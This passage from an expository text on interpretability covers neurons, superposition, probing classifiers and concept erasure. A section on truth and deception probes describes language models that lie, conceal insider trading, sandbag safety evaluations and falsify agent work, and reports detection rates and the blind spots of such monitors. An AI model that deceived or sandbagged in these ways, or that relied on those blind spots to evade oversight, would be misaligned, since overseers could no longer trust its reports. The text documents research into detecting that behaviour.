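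Huang and colleagues avoided part of this difficulty by swapping neurons' activations between inputs, such as two prompts about different years, and checking whether the model's answer changed accordingly. Neurons chosen using GPT-4's explanations did about as well as randomly chosen ones in most tasks, though tasks with numbers were an exception. Neurons whose activations tracked the relevant words in the test prompts did far better. Even then, changing the answers took hundreds of neurons, and the researchers found no task in which a single neuron was enough. OpenAI had itself warned that the explanations described only what activates a neuron, not what effect it has. For example, a neuron that responds to full stops might help the model predict a capital letter or count sentences.

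### Several meanings in one neuron

Many names given to neurons fail because the neuron is polysemantic. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) looked for separate meanings in neurons from three recent open models. A language model listed everything that a neuron's top-activating texts might have in common, and further steps split the list into single conditions and grouped similar ones. Neurons averaged 4.5 to 5.5 meanings in Llama 3.1 8B, depending on the layer, and 2.2 to 2.5 in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B.

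These counts depend on how finely the system divides concepts, and the instruction to keep every plausible cue probably raises them. The separate explanations also don't account for everything the neurons do. After several rounds of revision, predictions based on them correlated with the real activations at about 0.4 to 0.5 in Llama and 0.55 to 0.66 in the other two models.

Polysemantic neurons are not necessarily a fault of training. If the cause is superposition, the network gives each feature its own direction in the space of activations, meaning its own pattern across several neurons, and there can be more directions than neurons. Suppose that a network has to keep track of three features of a text, namely whether it is in French, whether it is sarcastic and whether it is about chess, and has only two neurons for the purpose. For simplicity, these neurons have no ReLU, so their activations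 can be negative. The three directions can point 120 degrees apart:

| Feature present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| French | 0.87 | 0.5 |
| Sarcasm | −0.87 | 0.5 |
| Chess | 0 | −1 |

A later unit can recover a feature by multiplying the two activations by that feature's row and adding the products. For French, the sum is 0.87 × neuron 1 + 0.5 × neuron 2. This equals 1 for a French text and −0.5 for a text with either of the other features, and ReLU turns the −0.5 into zero. The network can recover any of the three features perfectly, as long as only one is present at a time.

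If a text is both French and sarcastic, the activations add up to 0 and 1, and each feature comes out at half strength. If all three features are present, the activations cancel out. Rare features seldom collide like this. If each one occurs independently in 1% of texts, two or more occur together in only about 0.03%. This is why *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes rare features as the natural candidates for superposition, while frequent ones may need directions that overlap less with others. In a real network with thousands of dimensions, the directions can be almost perpendicular, as *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) explains, so each feature disturbs the others much less than in this example.

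Neuron 2 responds equally to French and to sarcasm, but it activates most on the few texts that are both. Someone who recorded its activations and read only the top examples might call it a detector of sarcastic French. In a dataset without French, it would look like a sarcasm detector.

Most of the evidence for superposition comes from small artificial networks. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) describes networks that developed both polysemantic neurons and neurons with a single clear meaning, sometimes in the same layer, much as real networks do. The researchers expected these broad phenomena to carry over to real networks but were much less sure about the exact geometry. Researchers have also tried to design networks with less superposition. The softmax linear unit, an alternative to ReLU, increased the number of neurons with a single meaning but made others harder to interpret. Keller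 and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, report that automatic summaries of neurons in such models were accurate in early layers but less accurate in later ones.

### The BERT illusion

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found that the name given to a neuron in a real language model can depend on the dataset. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, they studied the final layer of BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018. They fed it sentences from several sources and read the ten that most strongly activated each neuron.

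The top sentences for neuron 221 from the website Quora asked about the meaning of songs, such as one by Johnny Cash. Those from Wikipedia reported historical events and began with a date, and those from novels described people taking something out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. Any one of these lists alone would have suggested a clear name for the neuron.

To find out how common this was, the researchers asked people to look for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing how each set had been chosen. Some sets held the sentences that most activated a neuron, some held those that most activated a random direction (an arbitrary weighted mixture of all the neurons), and some were chosen at random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets from neurons, 82% of those from random directions and 14% of the randomly chosen sets. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns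 across the study's four datasets.

The result for random directions is the most damaging, because if an arbitrary mixture of neurons looks as meaningful as a real neuron, a consistent list of examples is no evidence that the neuron represents anything in particular. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the result mainly to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences have similar activations, so the ten furthest in any direction are often close together and share a topic. Each dataset also occupies its own region, and the furthest sentences in one region may be unrelated to those in another. The annotators contributed too, since some found patterns far more readily than others.

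The study covered only 25 neurons and 33 random directions, and it did not show that BERT's neurons are meaningless. For nearly 2% of neuron-word pairs, the word became steadily more common in all four datasets as the neuron's activation increased, or steadily rarer in all four. Chance would produce far fewer such pairs. Top-activating examples are a poor way to find these patterns because they show only the highest activations. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing any interpretation on several datasets.

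### Two hundred neurons for subject-verb agreement

Partly because of such results, many researchers stopped analyzing single neurons and looked for better units. A popular tool for finding them is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), an additional network that learns to rewrite activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. The aim is to undo superposition, so that each feature has one meaning. However, the rewritten version leaves out part of the original activations.

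In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that the case against neurons rested partly on measuring the wrong activations. In Llama 3.1 8B, each MLP computes 14,336 activations for every token, applying a nonlinear function to each unit separately. The down-projection weights then mix these activations into a shorter list of numbers, which the MLP adds to the residual stream. Earlier comparisons with SAEs had treated the numbers in this shorter list as the neurons, while Arora and colleagues used the activations before the mixing.

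They tested both on subject-verb agreement. The model should prefer "have" after "The secretaries near the cars" and "has" after "The secretary near the cars". The benchmark has four sentence patterns of this kind, some with a clause between subject and verb. For each pattern, they used 300 pairs of sentences to rank neurons by their estimated effect on the logit difference between the two verb forms. They kept the highest-ranked neurons as the circuit and tested it on 40 new pairs.

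The test used ablation, with each ablated neuron set to its average activation over a dataset. Faithfulness measures how much of the logit difference survives when only the circuit is left intact:

faithfulness = (circuit only − everything ablated) / (full model − everything ablated)

If the logit difference is 5 in the full model, 1 with every candidate neuron ablated and 4.8 with only the circuit intact, faithfulness is (4.8 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 0.95. A second measure, completeness, uses the same formula but ablates the circuit and leaves the other neurons intact, so the ideal value is 0. It can detect backup neurons missing from the circuit. In the two-path example, a circuit with h1 but not h2 would fail the completeness test because h2 alone can keep the output at 1.

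Circuits built from the activations before the mixing could be about 100 times smaller than those built from the mixed outputs. Neurons still needed somewhat larger circuits than SAE features when the researchers ranked them by Integrated Gradients, the attribution method covered by the impossibility theorem. The researchers then used RelP, a newer method that holds the model's nonlinear steps fixed at the values they took on the given input and calculates gradients through the simplified model. With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, which made neurons as sparse a basis as SAE features. The researchers obtained similar results with Gemma 2 models of 2 and 9 billion parameters, though only with Integrated Gradients.

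Arora and colleagues suggest that the mixing matters because the activations before it form a privileged basis, meaning that the architecture gives individual units a special status. For example, ReLU turns the values 1 and −1 into 1 and 0, but rotating the pair by 45 degrees, applying ReLU and rotating back gives 1 and −1. The result depends on how the information is divided between the units, which creates pressure during training to line features up with them. After the mixing, the network only adds the numbers to the stream, so there is much less pressure to favor one set of axes over another. This may also partly explain why random directions looked as meaningful as neurons in BERT, since Bolukbasi and colleagues recorded a layer's final output, not the units inside its MLP.

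The figure of 200 counts a unit separately at each token position, and it comes from short sentences built on fixed patterns. The list of neurons also covers only the MLPs, so it does not explain how attention heads move information about the subject to the position where the model predicts the verb.

### Effective neurons with misleading names

A small set of neurons can control a behaviour without each neuron having a single meaning. In the example with French, sarcasm and chess, both neurons would seem to detect only sarcasm if nothing else varied in the dataset. Together they could control any output that depended on sarcasm, but they would still respond to French and chess in other text.

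The agreement circuits contain neurons of this mixed kind. Arora and colleagues examined a larger circuit of 500 neurons for sentences like the one about the secretaries. The highest-scoring neuron at the last word before the verb had positive activations on the English word "it" and negative ones on various Russian nouns and pronouns. Another neuron responded to the end of phrases that join two names with "and", such as "Bagby and Nimer". Such phrases take a plural verb, so the neuron is relevant to agreement, but an automatic explanation had described it as responding to the names of scholars.

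The mismatch was greater in arithmetic. The researchers gave the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and looked for neurons whose contribution to the answer depended on its last digit. When they compared a random sum ending in 7 with a random sum ending in another digit, one neuron's attribution score was higher for the sum ending in 7 99% of the time. Its automatic explanation mentioned years ending in 7 in discussions of American presidents, which at least hints at the digit. A neuron that did the same for sums ending in 1 had an explanation about the word "and" before a list. Both explanations came from ordinary text and may well be accurate there, but they would not have helped anyone find the neurons that matter for addition.

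Some influential neurons may have no specific meaning. When Arora and colleagues traced circuits for other tasks, including multi-step questions about state capitals, the same 12 neurons appeared for every dataset and at many token positions. These neurons were always active and seemed to carry no task-specific information, so the researchers removed them from the circuits by hand.

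## Training a probe to read a property from activations

Sorting a neuron's top examples leaves a person to guess what they have in common. A probe works the other way round. The researcher chooses a property in advance, such as the tense of a sentence, and trains a small classifier to predict it from all the activations in a layer at once. The property can therefore be spread over many polysemantic neurons. The procedure has five steps:

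1. Freeze the network, so that its weights no longer change.
2. Run it on inputs with known labels z (say, 1 for past tense and 0 for present) and record one layer's activations h for each input.
3. Fit a classifier that predicts z from h. The usual choice is logistic regression, p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵘ) turns any number into a probability. Training chooses w and b to minimise the loss −Σ [z log p + (1 − z) log(1 − p)].
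4. Measure the classifier's accuracy on inputs left out of its training.
5. Repeat for every layer.

The weights w define a direction in the space of activations, and the prediction depends only on how far the activations lie along it.

In the two-path example, a probe on the hidden units can use a weight of 10 for h3, weights of 0 for h1 and h2, and a bias of −5. It then assigns B = 1 a probability of 0.993 when B is 1 and 0.007 when B is 0, so it is right every time. Yet the network's output does not depend on h3. The sum s = h1 + h2, computed one step later, does not depend on B, so if A and B vary independently, no probe on s can predict B better than chance.

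### What an accuracy figure depends on

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, asks whether a score of 87.8 is high or low. The answer depends on the probe and its training data as well as on the network. If 85% of the test sentences are in the past tense, a classifier that always answers "past" scores 85% without using the activations. Researchers compare probes with this kind of baseline, with classifiers that see only simpler inputs, such as a fixed list of numbers for each word, or with probes on a network with random weights.

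The choice of probe matters because a powerful one can compute a property that the network itself does not compute. Suppose the property is whether A and B differ. A linear probe on h1, h2 and h3 can get at most three of the four possible inputs right, while a probe with its own hidden layer can get all four. The layer contains the information, but the probe, not the network, compares A with B.

The main argument for linear probes is that a unit in the next layer also starts by taking a weighted sum of the activations, so it could pick up whatever a linear probe finds. But a network has many non-linear steps and may store a property in a form that only non-linear steps can recover. A linear probe would miss that property, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that it was absent.

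### Control tasks

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure how much of a probe's score comes from the probe itself learning the task. They trained probes to identify each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, a 2018 language model with an older design than the transformer. They then created a control task that randomly assigns each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags, which the word keeps wherever it appears. For example, "dog" might be tagged as a preposition in every sentence. Because the tags are random, a probe can learn them only by memorising each word's tag.

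A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. (It has nothing to do with the class selectivity of a unit.) On ELMo's first layer above the word vectors, the results were:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

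The large probe scored a tenth of a percentage point higher than the linear probe on the real task and could memorise nearly everything. It often labelled the "Systems" in a company name as a plural, apparently because it combined the final "s" with signs that the word was a proper noun. The linear probe made this mistake much less often but was worse at telling adjectives from nouns in phrases like "rental equipment".

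Selectivity also complicates comparisons between layers. Linear probes did slightly better on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), which earlier researchers had taken to mean that the first layer represents parts of speech better. But selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes the word itself easier to recognise, which a probe can use as a shortcut to the word's usual tag.

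Some researchers dispute that a good probe should be bad at memorising. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, point out that memorising words is a large part of knowing a language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that reached 74.48% accuracy on random tags, which made it look the least selective of those compared, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. I think control tasks are useful for showing that two probes with the same accuracy may have reached it in different ways, but less useful for choosing the right probe.

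Researchers still use control probes, adapted to other problems. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching in a particular activation from a model's written reasoning would succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The researchers therefore trained control probes on the same labels, shuffled among activations from the same position. They compared the real and control probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random success higher than a random failure. The real probes beat the controls by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so they were detecting more than position.

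### Counting the bits

In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) measured how difficult it is for a probe to reach its accuracy. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have a network's activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If a shared probe assigns probability p to the correct label, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits. This is about 0.014 bits when p = 0.99, and about 5.5 bits when the probe guesses uniformly among 45 labels.

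Bob also needs the probe. In the version that is easiest to carry out, the online code, Alice sends the labels in blocks. She sends the first block of t₁ labels without any probe. Both of them train the same probe on it, use that probe to encode the second block, retrain on both blocks, and so on. With K possible labels, the total is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(block i + 1)

where pᵢ is the probability from the probe trained on the first i blocks. If a few examples are enough to reveal a clear pattern, the later blocks are cheap. If the probe has to memorise, it keeps paying for words it has not yet seen. A second version charges directly for the probe's weights and gave similar results.

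Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment with a larger probe. On ELMo's lowest layer, where each word has the same activations in every sentence, the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), but the code for the real tags was shorter, at 173,000 bits compared with 302,000 for the random tags. One layer up, the code took 96,000 bits for the real tags and 515,000 for the random ones. Of ten probes of different sizes and shapes, eight were more accurate on the random tags at the lowest layer, but the code for the real tags was shorter with all ten.

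Description length and selectivity rank ELMo's first two layers above the word vectors differently. The real tags take fewer bits on the first layer than on the second (96,000 against 115,000), but selectivity is higher on the second. Description length measures how easily a probe can learn the tags from a layer, while selectivity also depends on how hard it is to memorise words from that layer. Neither measures which layer ELMo relies on.

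### Why a layer can't know more than its input

Researchers often describe probing as measuring how much information a layer contains about a property. Pimentel and colleagues took this literally and reached an awkward conclusion. If T is the property and R the activations, the information that R provides about T is

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

where H(T) is the uncertainty about T, in bits, and H(T | R) is what remains once R is known. A theorem called the data-processing inequality states that no calculation on a sentence S can add information about T, so I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S). If the network also never gives two sentences exactly the same activations, someone could in principle work back from the activations to the sentence, and the two quantities are equal. BERT's activations then contain exactly as much information about grammar as the raw text does.

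By this measure, a bigger probe is better. A probe's average loss in bits can't fall below H(T | R), the uncertainty about the property T that remains given the activations R. A probe can therefore only underestimate the information, and the probe with the lowest loss underestimates it least. Pimentel and colleagues see no difference between a probe that "learns the task" and one that finds the information in the activations.

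They also estimated how much BERT's activations add to a fixed vector for each word. For English parts of speech, the initial uncertainty was 3.61 bits. The fixed vectors reduced it to 0.39 bits and BERT's activations to 0.23, a gain of 0.16 bits. In six of the eleven languages, the estimated gain was zero or negative, which the theorem rules out. The negative values come from imperfect probes and limited training data.

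The theorem is correct, but it makes the amount of information the wrong thing to measure for understanding a network. The pixels of a photograph already contain all the information a classifier could use to tell whether it shows a dog. The network puts that information into a form from which a few simple steps can extract the answer. Pimentel and colleagues recommend that probing research concentrate on this ease of extraction, which code length is one way to measure. The theorem also implies that later layers cannot recover information from a layer that has lost it. In the two-path example, s is the same whether B is 0 or 1, so no later layer can recover B from s.

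### Properties the task didn't need

Even an easily extracted property may be irrelevant to what the network does. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* by training four types of network to decide whether one sentence follows from another. From a large dataset, they kept only the pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the decision. For comparison, they trained the same four types on an equally large random sample of the full dataset.

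Probes then predicted the tense of new sentences, where chance was 50%. They were right 78% to 83% of the time in the networks whose task did not require tense and 80% to 83% of the time in the others. The results were similar for whether the subject or object was singular or plural.

Much of this information came from the word vectors the networks started with. When the researchers replaced these with random numbers before training, the probe's accuracy on tense fell to between 61% and 64%, which was still above chance and about the same in both groups. They also made an artificial task in which the network had to compare the first letters of two strings. In one version, they inserted the letter "c" into half the strings at random. A probe could detect whether a string contained the "c" with accuracy well above chance, even though the letter had no bearing on the answer. Smaller networks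 retained less of this irrelevant information.

These results show that a probe's accuracy would look the same if the networks trained on ordinary data ignored tense, but they don't prove that the networks did ignore it. Ravichander and colleagues suggest that a failed probe can be more informative than a successful one, although a linear probe may fail because the property is stored non-linearly. To find out whether a network uses the information, researchers can delete the direction a probe has found and see what changes.

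### Probes for truth

Many recent probes are trained to detect whether a statement is true or whether a model is lying. These probes matter for safety because a working lie detector could catch a model even when its text shows no sign of lying. They also take very little compute to run, since each response needs only a weighted sum.

Researchers found in 2023 that linear probes can separate true from false statements using a language model's activations. The wording of the statements seems to account for little of this result. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) trained classifiers on the words alone and found that they performed close to chance on most of the datasets used for truth probes.

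A probe faces a harder test on statements unlike those in its training data. In the two-path example, suppose B always equals A in the training data. All three hidden units then predict B equally well, and logistic regression with the usual penalty on large weights divides the weight equally among them. In effect, the probe adds up h1, h2 and h3 and predicts that B is 1 if the total is above 1.5. This works perfectly when A and B are equal. But if A is 1 and B is 0, the total is 2 and the probe predicts 1, and if A is 0 and B is 1, the total is 1 and it predicts 0. The probe is therefore wrong whenever A and B differ, even though h3 still holds a copy of B.

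Something very similar happens in language models. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on simple factual statements and tested them on negated statements of the same kind. From the fourth layer on, the probes were almost perfect on statements without "not". On negated statements, probes in layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0, meaning they consistently mistook true statements for false ones and vice versa. The problem went away in the middle layers. The early probes may have found something that accompanies truth only in statements without "not".

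*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) reports that truth probes for medical questions failed under negation and on text from a different source, but mostly kept working when the register changed.

### Probes for deception

A false statement may be an honest mistake, so a lie detector has to detect something other than falsehood. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, built the best-known probe for this in 2025. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. The model is told to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, and the same factual statement, such as one about the blue whale, follows either instruction. The probe learns to tell from the activations which instruction the model received. The probe is not given the last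 five tokens of the statement, so that it can't simply learn whether the statement is true.

The probe transferred well to more realistic situations. On Llama 3.3 70B, it had an AUROC above 0.96 in tests where the model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation. But it sometimes gave high scores to honest responses, and later work found that such probes often react to fiction and role-play.

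Natarajan and colleagues tried the same method on ten datasets of deceptive and honest responses from Gemma 2 9B. The average AUROC was 0.689, with a high of 0.984 on a game in which the model has to convince someone of a falsehood. The low was 0.374, which is worse than guessing, on questions where the model knows the facts but is under pressure to misstate them. Probes trained and tested on the same dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so the activations did contain a signal that separated the two kinds of response, but the general-purpose probe used the wrong direction to read it.

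The researchers trained 2,000 probes with different settings to find out what makes a probe transfer. The wording of the honest and deceptive instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, while the choice of factual statements explained 2.5% and the choice among three layers 2.7%. They conclude that such probes detect the intent to deceive, but I don't think this follows. The two classes differ only in the instruction, so it is bound to strongly influence what the probe learns, whether that is intent, role-play or something else. In one of their examples, a model acting as a Boeing spokesperson truthfully answers a question about the 737 MAX, and the standard probe classifies the answer as deceptive. The probe may have been responding to the model's departure from its role.

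The average rose to 0.797 when the researchers used the best instruction for each dataset, but they chose those instructions after seeing the results. A fairer test used artificial examples of 16 kinds of deception, and knowing which kind to expect helped for most of them. The probe designed for a given kind beat the standard probe on 12 of the 16.

The choice of layer may matter more than the 2.7% suggests. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) trained a probe on prompts that told a model to deceive and tested it on responses in which the model deceived without being told to. Accuracy was at chance level (50%) at layers 20 and 25, but 87% at layer 35. A probe trained on spontaneous deception and tested on instructed deception got 98% at layer 35.

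Some probes transfer almost perfectly. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies in English had an AUROC of 1.000 on lies in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German. The models were small, with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, and they lied because they had been instructed to. Instructed lies are probably the easiest kind to detect, since the instruction itself leaves a trace in the activations.

### Lies and honest denials in the same words

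The most difficult cases are lies about what a model knows. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) used Liars' Bench, a collection of 72,863 lies and honest responses from four open models. In one of the benchmark's seven datasets, a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question, although it has been shown to know the answer. The benchmark's standard probe, which reads layer 20 of Llama 3.3 70B, had an AUROC of 0.12 on this dataset.

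A high score on this dataset might not show that a probe detects lying. Of Llama's 139 lies, 125 were denials of knowledge, and a rule that only checks whether the response is a denial has an AUROC of 0.916 without using activations. The researchers therefore also compared 78 lies with 112 honest responses, where every response in both groups was the sentence "I do not know the answer." On this subset, their directions based on deceptive and honest role-play did no better on Llama than random directions might.

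They had more success with a direction for knowledge itself. They took 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, followed each with the same denial, and subtracted one group's average activations from the other's. This direction separated lies from identically worded honest denials in two of the four models and narrowly in a third. The two sets of questions also differed in topic and form, so the direction may partly reflect those differences.

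### Detection rates and false alarms

AUROC can make a probe look better than it would be in use, because it averages over every possible threshold, including those that would flag a large share of honest responses. When Al Zami and colleagues tested six detectors on four models, with thresholds set to flag 1% of each dataset's honest answers, no detector caught more than 47% of the lies on any model.

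*AgentDecept* (2026) reports an even larger contrast for AI agents that falsify their work. The probe's AUROC was 0.979, but it caught only 56.8% of the falsifications at a 2% false-alarm rate and 18.9% at a 1% rate. If it monitored 100,000 responses, 100 of them deceptive, and had the same detection rate and 2% false-alarm rate per response, it would catch about 57 deceptive responses and flag about 2,000 honest ones. It could still be useful for choosing which responses a person or a slower system should check.

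The researchers had GLM-4.7-Flash process transcripts of agents running on a different model, Gemini, and trained the probe on GLM's activations. The result therefore shows that the transcripts contained signs of falsification that the probe could detect from GLM's activations, but it is not evidence about what went on inside Gemini.

Probes might transfer better if they used fewer directions. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) searched among the directions in which a model's activations vary most and found that 8 to 15 of them were enough. A probe restricted to these directions and trained on one kind of deception detected another kind almost as well as a probe trained on that other kind. The two kinds evidently share some signals, but finding them took labelled examples of the second kind, which a monitor for unfamiliar kinds of deception would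 not have.

### Do sparse autoencoders make better probes?

If each feature of a sparse autoencoder has one meaning, it should be easier to isolate the relevant one by training a probe on a few of them. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), using 113 datasets with yes-or-no labels, such as whether a headline had appeared on a front page. They ran Gemma 2 9B on each text and selected the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differed most between the two classes. They fitted logistic regression to those features and compared it with five kinds of classifier trained on the raw activations.

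One study tested whether sparse autoencoders improve probing when there are few training examples, the classes are very unequal in size, some labels are wrong, or the test data differ from the training data. Adding sparse autoencoder probes to the available methods did not improve the average result in any of these conditions. With ample, balanced data, they beat the other probes on only 2.2% of the datasets.

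A feature can be easy to name and still generalise poorly. In one case, a single feature detected the phrase "living room" in English texts with an AUROC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the texts into French, the AUROC fell to 0.64 because the feature did not respond to the French phrase at all. The name "living rooms" would therefore have been accurate only for English.

The features did help to find faults in the data. In a dataset for telling human writing from AI writing, one useful feature responded mostly to punctuation, which led the researchers to find that the AI texts more often ended in a full stop. But they could also find this with ordinary logistic regression, by looking at the tokens it scored highest. The study is strong evidence against using these autoencoders to improve probes, though it doesn't rule out other uses, such as suggesting properties that nobody had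 thought to label.

### A probe that knew more than the model reported

A probe can also find information that a model fails to report. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, gave the language model OLMo 3 32B a list of nine short sentences. They altered its activations for one of them, leaving the words unchanged, and asked the model which sentence it was. The alteration added the same vector to the residual stream at every token of the chosen sentence:

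h ← h + α · r · v

where v is a direction of length 1, r is the typical size of the activations at that layer, and α is the strength. In the main experiment α was 4, so the added vector was four times as large as a typical activation vector. A linear probe then tried to identify the sentence from the activations at the last token of the prompt, the position where the model gives its answer.

OLMo's developers have published versions of the model from throughout its training, so the researchers could follow both scores over time. The information was available at the right position long before the model could output it. Early in training, after 8.4 billion tokens of text, the probe was right 98.3% of the time and the model 11.1%, the rate expected from guessing among nine sentences. In the finished base model, the probe scored 99.1% and the model 89.6%.

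The comparison somewhat favours the probe, because it learned from 288 labelled examples while the model had none in its prompt. The model's answers also depended heavily on which layer the researchers altered. When they altered layer 6 instead of layer 0, at the same strength, the finished model's accuracy was only 37.7%.

Some researchers treat success at tasks like finding an altered sentence as a sign that models can observe their own processing. Rubin and colleagues argue that the task may require much less, since a simple linear probe can also find the sentence. They do not know how the finished model arrives at its answers. It may use the signal that the probe found, or a different one that also depends on which sentence was altered.

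## Erasing information to test whether the model uses it

A perfectly accurate probe shows that a property can be read from a network's activations, but the network may never use that property, as with B in the two-path example. To test whether it does, researchers erase the information the probe reads, let the network finish its computation, and check whether its performance drops.

The simplest version deletes one direction. Scale a linear probe's weights to length 1 and call the result w. The number h·w then measures how far the activations h lie along that direction, and the researcher subtracts exactly that much:

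h′ = h − (h·w)w

If h = (3, 4) and w = (1, 0), then h·w = 3, and deleting the component of h along w leaves h′ = (0, 4). After the deletion, h′·w is zero for every input, so the probe always gives the same answer. Researchers often take a large fall in the network's performance as evidence that it needs the property, and no fall as evidence that it doesn't.

### Two equally good probes

The two-path example shows that both inferences are unreliable. Since h1 and h2 both equal A, a probe for A can put all its weight on h1 or split it equally between h1 and h2 and be perfectly accurate either way. Suppose A is 1 and B is 0, so the hidden units are (1, 1, 0) and the output is 1.

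| Probe direction w | Activations after deletion | Is A still readable? | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | Yes, from h2 | 1 |
| (0.71, 0.71, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | No | 0 |

A researcher using the first probe would conclude that the network doesn't need A, while a researcher using the second would conclude that it does, even though the network is the same. The results differ only because the probes divide their weight differently between interchangeable units, which can depend on something as minor as the penalty on large weights.

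Deletion can also remove too much. Suppose B always equals A in the data, and a researcher tests whether the network uses B. A probe that weights all three hidden units equally predicts B perfectly, and deleting its direction changes their values from (1, 1, 1) to (0, 0, 0). The output falls from 1 to 0, although B has no effect on it. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) reports that probes put some weight on other features even in a setup designed to favour the intended concept.

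### Iterative nullspace projection

If a property survives in other directions, the obvious remedy is to keep deleting. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced a method for this called iterative nullspace projection. A classifier's nullspace is the set of activations to which its weights give a score of zero. The method has four steps:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the activations.
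2. Project the activations onto its nullspace, which deletes every direction the classifier uses. A yes-or-no property takes one direction per round, and a property with k classes takes up to k.
3. Train a new classifier on what remains and delete its directions too.
4. Stop when a new classifier does no better than always guessing the most common class.

In the two-path example, if the first classifier for A relies on h1, the second has to use h2. After two rounds A is gone, while B is still in h3.

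Ravfogel and colleagues tried the method on vectors for words with strong male or female associations. A linear classifier at first told the two groups apart with 100% accuracy, but only 49.3% after 35 rounds. A small network with one hidden layer still reached 85.0%, because the method removes only information that linear classifiers can use.

### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used iterative nullspace projection to test which grammatical properties BERT uses to predict words. They erased one property at a time from the activations just before the prediction step. In the main experiment, the input included the word to be predicted, so BERT mostly had to reproduce it, and its accuracy was 94% before any erasure. As a control, they deleted as many random directions as they had deleted to erase the property.

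| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions deleted | Word accuracy after erasure | Word accuracy after random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation to another word | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
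| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes could read phrase boundaries well, but erasing them did no harm. Across the six properties, probe accuracy was almost unrelated to the damage from erasure (the rank correlation was below 0.1 in absolute value). Six properties are too few to rule out a relationship, but the phrase boundaries alone show that a property a probe can read need not matter to later steps. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have used these boundaries in earlier layers.

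The result for grammatical relations is much weaker than it looks. The erasure deleted 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations, and deleting random directions did nearly as much damage.

In another control, the researchers gave the correct labels back to the network and retrained its final step. Word accuracy rose to at least 92.7% for five of the properties but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, so erasing grammatical relations had removed other information too. This control cannot detect every such error, because if another property always matches the erased one, giving back the erased property's labels also restores the other property.

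The kinds of mistakes BERT made are better evidence. When the researchers hid each word from the input and erased information about its part of speech (one of 12 classes), BERT's accuracy fell from 78.0% to 4.3% on conjunctions but only from 42.9% to 34.3% on nouns. In some sentences, its prediction changed from "and" to "rotate", from "of" to "say", or from "a" to "final". We would expect such errors from a model that had lost track of which kind of word belonged in the gap.

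Erasing a property from an early layer doesn't necessarily keep it out of later ones. Elazar and colleagues erased part of speech from each of the first seven layers, one at a time, with no input words masked. Probes on the later layers lost only about 6 to 13 percentage points of accuracy. Those layers could have recovered the property from remaining non-linear traces or from the surrounding words.

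### LEACE

Iterative projection often deletes far more than it needs to. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that removing a single direction, the difference between two classes' average activations, hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of iterative projection.

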